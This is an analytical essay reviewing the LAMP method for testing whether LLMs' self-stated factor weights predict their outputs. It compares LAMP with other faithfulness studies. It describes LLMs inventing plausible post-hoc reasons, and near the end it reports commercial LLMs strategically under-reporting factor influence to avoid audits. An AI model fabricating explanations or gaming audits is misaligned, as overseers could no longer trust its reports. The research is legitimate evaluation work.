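Chen and colleagues raise the possibility in their slides that the surrogate might work only for artificial weights. To check, they had an LLM rewrite each text to shift the factors. In one review, "thoroughly uninteresting" became "somewhat engaging". The LLM under study then read the new text and reported a new probability and new weights, and the surrogate predicted that probability from the new weights.

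The surrogate's predictions correlated with the reported probabilities at between 0.70 and 0.99. On Pseudo-Harmful, its squared error ranged from 0.007 to 0.076 across the four LLMs, against 0.038 to 0.246 for SHAP and 0.242 to 0.424 for LIME. (One error listed for the baseline that always guesses 0.5 is 0.365. That is impossible, since such a guess can never be more than 0.5 away from a probability, and the same figure stands in the neighbouring row.)

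These results seem to conflict with the low R² values. On HateBenchSet, GPT-4.1-mini's surrogates have an R² of 0.17 around a text but a correlation of 0.97 on the rewrites. This is probably because most of the variation is between texts. If an LLM gives two reviews probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and gives their rewrites 0.90 and 0.10, a surrogate whose slopes are all zero would predict the original values for the rewrites, with a squared error of 0.0025. Always guessing 0.5 would have an error of 0.16. The natural baseline is the LLM's probability for the original text, because beating it would show that the slopes help predict the LLM's output on the rewrites.

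The rewrites also changed Gemini's weights on HateBenchSet by an average distance of only 0.011, so the surrogate could fit well there even with inaccurate slopes. For the other three LLMs, the distances reported for IMDb and HateBenchSet are identical to three decimals, which suggests a copying error.

LIME is at a disadvantage in this test because it treats replacing "thoroughly uninteresting" with "somewhat engaging" only as removing the original phrase. For LAMP, the LLM generates new weights based on the new text, in the same reply as the probability that LAMP has to predict.

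### Judges and gastroenterologists

Human evaluators compared the sign of each coefficient with the direction of effect they expected the factor to have. Random signs would match about half the time. For film reviews, the signs matched for 84% of GPT-4.1-mini's factors and for 62% to 70% of the other LLMs' factors. The match rate ranged from 60% to 78% on Pseudo-Harmful and from 60% to 68% on HateBenchSet.

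The clinical test used 13 published case reports in gastroenterology, which three physicians assessed without knowing the diagnosis. Agreement with the physicians was 70% for GPT-4.1-mini, 65% for Claude, 62% for Gemini and 46% for Mistral, while the physicians agreed with one another 63.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the factors and coefficients of GPT-4.1-mini and Claude align more closely with each physician than the physicians do with each other. If each case had five factors, each LLM would have 65 coefficients, and the standard error of its agreement rate would be about six percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini exceeds the agreement among physicians by 6.5 points, or about one standard error, and Claude exceeds it by 1.5 points.

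Agreement with experts is also a measure of plausibility, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave. Agreement is especially easy to achieve in LAMP because a factor such as "scathing tone" already contains its expected direction, and an LLM told to give it more weight should report a lower probability of a positive review. The mismatches may therefore be more informative than the matches. For Claude on film reviews, 38% of the coefficients had the unexpected sign, which could be due to noisy slopes or to the LLM not using the weights as instructed.

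### What changed between 2025 and 2026

In the first version, from May 2025, the L in LAMP stood for "Linear", and the abstract claimed that many LLMs "exhibit locally linear decision landscapes". The version published at the AISTATS conference in May 2026 has "Local" in the name, and its abstract describes "locally approximated linear decision landscapes" that overall agree with human judgements. The new wording claims less about LLMs, because anyone can fit a linear approximation to any surface.

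The wording changed but LAMP's R² values did not, and they support the weaker claim better. Some strong statements remain. The paper's discussion calls the self-reported factors "bona-fide control dials", and in the slides Chen and colleagues describe GPT-4.1-mini as consistently the strongest, although its linear fit ranks third of four on HateBenchSet.

The published version also compares LAMP with Integrated Gradients, which requires access to the model's internals, on two open Qwen3 models and HateBenchSet:

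| Model | Surrogate | R² | Squared error on rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LAMP | 0.41 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B | Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-14B | LAMP | 0.37 | 0.106 |
| Qwen3-14B | Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.022 |

LAMP had a higher R² than Integrated Gradients on both models, but its error on rewritten texts was five to six times as large. The errors varied so much between texts that the difference in error is not statistically significant for either model, and Chen and colleagues describe the methods as on par. The two surrogates also predict different outputs. LAMP's predicts the probability the model writes in its answer, while the one for Integrated Gradients predicts a probability computed from the model's internal scores. Still, the comparison does not support choosing a surrogate by its R².

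### Following the weights or having used them

The main objection to LAMP is that editing the weights in a prompt tests whether an LLM follows the weights it is given, not whether those weights drove its first answer. The prompt in step 4 includes an instruction to estimate a probability "by using the factors with respect to their importance weights", and an LLM that follows instructions will do so wherever the weights came from.

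An LLM could label reviews by looking for the word "superb" and then make up five plausible reasons. If it were given those reasons back with new weights, it could compute a weighted average as instructed. LAMP would then find a good linear fit, and human judges would approve of the signs, although none of the five reasons had affected the original label. Conversely, an LLM whose stated weights did reflect its reasoning might reread the review, ignore the edited weights and repeat its first answer, and LAMP would return slopes near zero.

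Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that they measure consistency, not causes. The published abstract offers LAMP as a way to assess whether a model "appears to behave consistently with the explanations it provides". They cite Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), who argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that existing faithfulness tests look only at outputs and so check self-consistency. The reply is fair, and consistency is useful to measure, because an explanation that an LLM contradicts in its next reply is of little use for predicting the LLM's behaviour. But consistency does not support a causal reading of the abstract's other claim, that LAMP reveals how much the stated factors steer the model's decisions.

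The rewriting test answers part of the objection because it changes the text. But the new weights and the new probability still come from a single reply, and an LLM that makes up reasons to suit its answer would produce matching pairs. A more direct control would be to repeat step 4 with high weights on factors the LLM never named, such as the length of the review. If the probability responds to these factors as readily as to the LLM's own, the slopes mostly measure how far the LLM adjusts its answer to fit whatever weights it is given.

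Other researchers also edit stated reasons. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) separates tests that change the input from tests that change the written reasoning, and notes that altering the same number of reasoning steps may be a stronger change in some tasks than in others. The same doubt applies to LAMP, since moving every weight by 0.1 may matter a lot for one list of factors and hardly at all for another.

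*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a metric close to LAMP's design. It edits an LLM's explanation to support another label, gives the edited version to the same LLM as context for the original question, and counts the explanation as faithful if the answer switches to that label. An LLM that follows whatever is in its prompt would get a perfect score.

### Comparing stated weights with the weights behind the choices

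One can test the causal claim by estimating the weights from an LLM's choices and comparing them with the weights it reports. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They fine-tuned both on the choices of 100 invented agents, each of whom picked between two options, such as condos, that differed in five attributes. Random weights on the attributes determined each agent's choices but never appeared in the training data. The LLMs then made 50 new choices per agent, and a logistic regression on those choices estimated the weights they were using. In separate prompts, the LLMs reported how heavily they weighed each attribute.

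The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense cannot explain these correlations, because the weights were random and the original models' guesses correlated with them at only 0.10 and −0.01. For preferences that the fine-tuning had not instilled, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.40. They rose to 0.71 and 0.70 after the team trained the models on examples of accurate reports. A correlation of 0.46 means that the reported weights share about a fifth of their variance with the weights behind the choices, so the reports are informative but a poor basis for a detailed feature ranking.

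This test also depends on a linear model, the logistic regression. The choice rule was a weighted sum for the instilled preferences but may not have been for the others, in which case part of the mismatch could come from the regression.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) shows that the reason an LLM states can differ from the attribute that weighs most in a model fitted to its choices. Eight LLM configurations chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes at a low, medium or high level, and named the attribute that mattered most. A logistic regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, but the attribute the LLM named was the one that contributed most in that regression in only 61% of cases. The stated reasons were not arbitrary, since when the researchers replaced one drug attribute with an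 irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the LLMs named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

Agreement ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policies with extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raised agreement on every theme for three of the four model families and lowered it for Ministral-3-14B. The regression was also least accurate at predicting Ministral's choices with extended reasoning, at about 65%, so some of the apparent mismatches there may be errors in the reconstruction. LAMP's surrogate can mainly predict an LLM's outputs, and predicting them well does not guarantee that the LLM's stated reasons are accurate.

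### Changing the factor in the text

The other alternative is to keep the stated weights fixed and change the factor. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split an input into factors, ask the LLM to rate the influence of each from 0 to 1, and then replace one factor at a time. A factor's measured influence is the share of replacements that change the answer.

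In the paper's example, an LLM chooses between two job candidates and rates five factors: identity 0.1, behaviour 0.7, job requirements 0.9, qualifications 0 and the framing of the question 0.3. If the answer changes only when the requirements or the framing is replaced, the correct ratings are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The squared differences average 0.2, so the LLM's ratings score 0.8 out of 1, even though they badly overstate behaviour and understate framing.

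This design covers factors that the LLM left out of its explanation, because the analyst defines the list. LAMP's surrogate has no coordinate for an influence that the LLM never names, however large that influence is. But the analyst-defined design misses interactions because it changes one factor at a time, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

Each replacement also requires a query, so an auditor may prefer to check only the factors that the LLM rates highly. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can reward an LLM for under-reporting if its reports are scored. An estimate from a few replacements is noisy, so even an honest rating loses points when the auditor checks it, while a factor rated zero is not checked. When the prompt stated the payoffs, five commercial LLMs switched almost completely between honest reporting and under-reporting as the audit rule changed. Reserving a small part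 of the query budget for checks that do not depend on the ratings removes the advantage of rating everything at zero.
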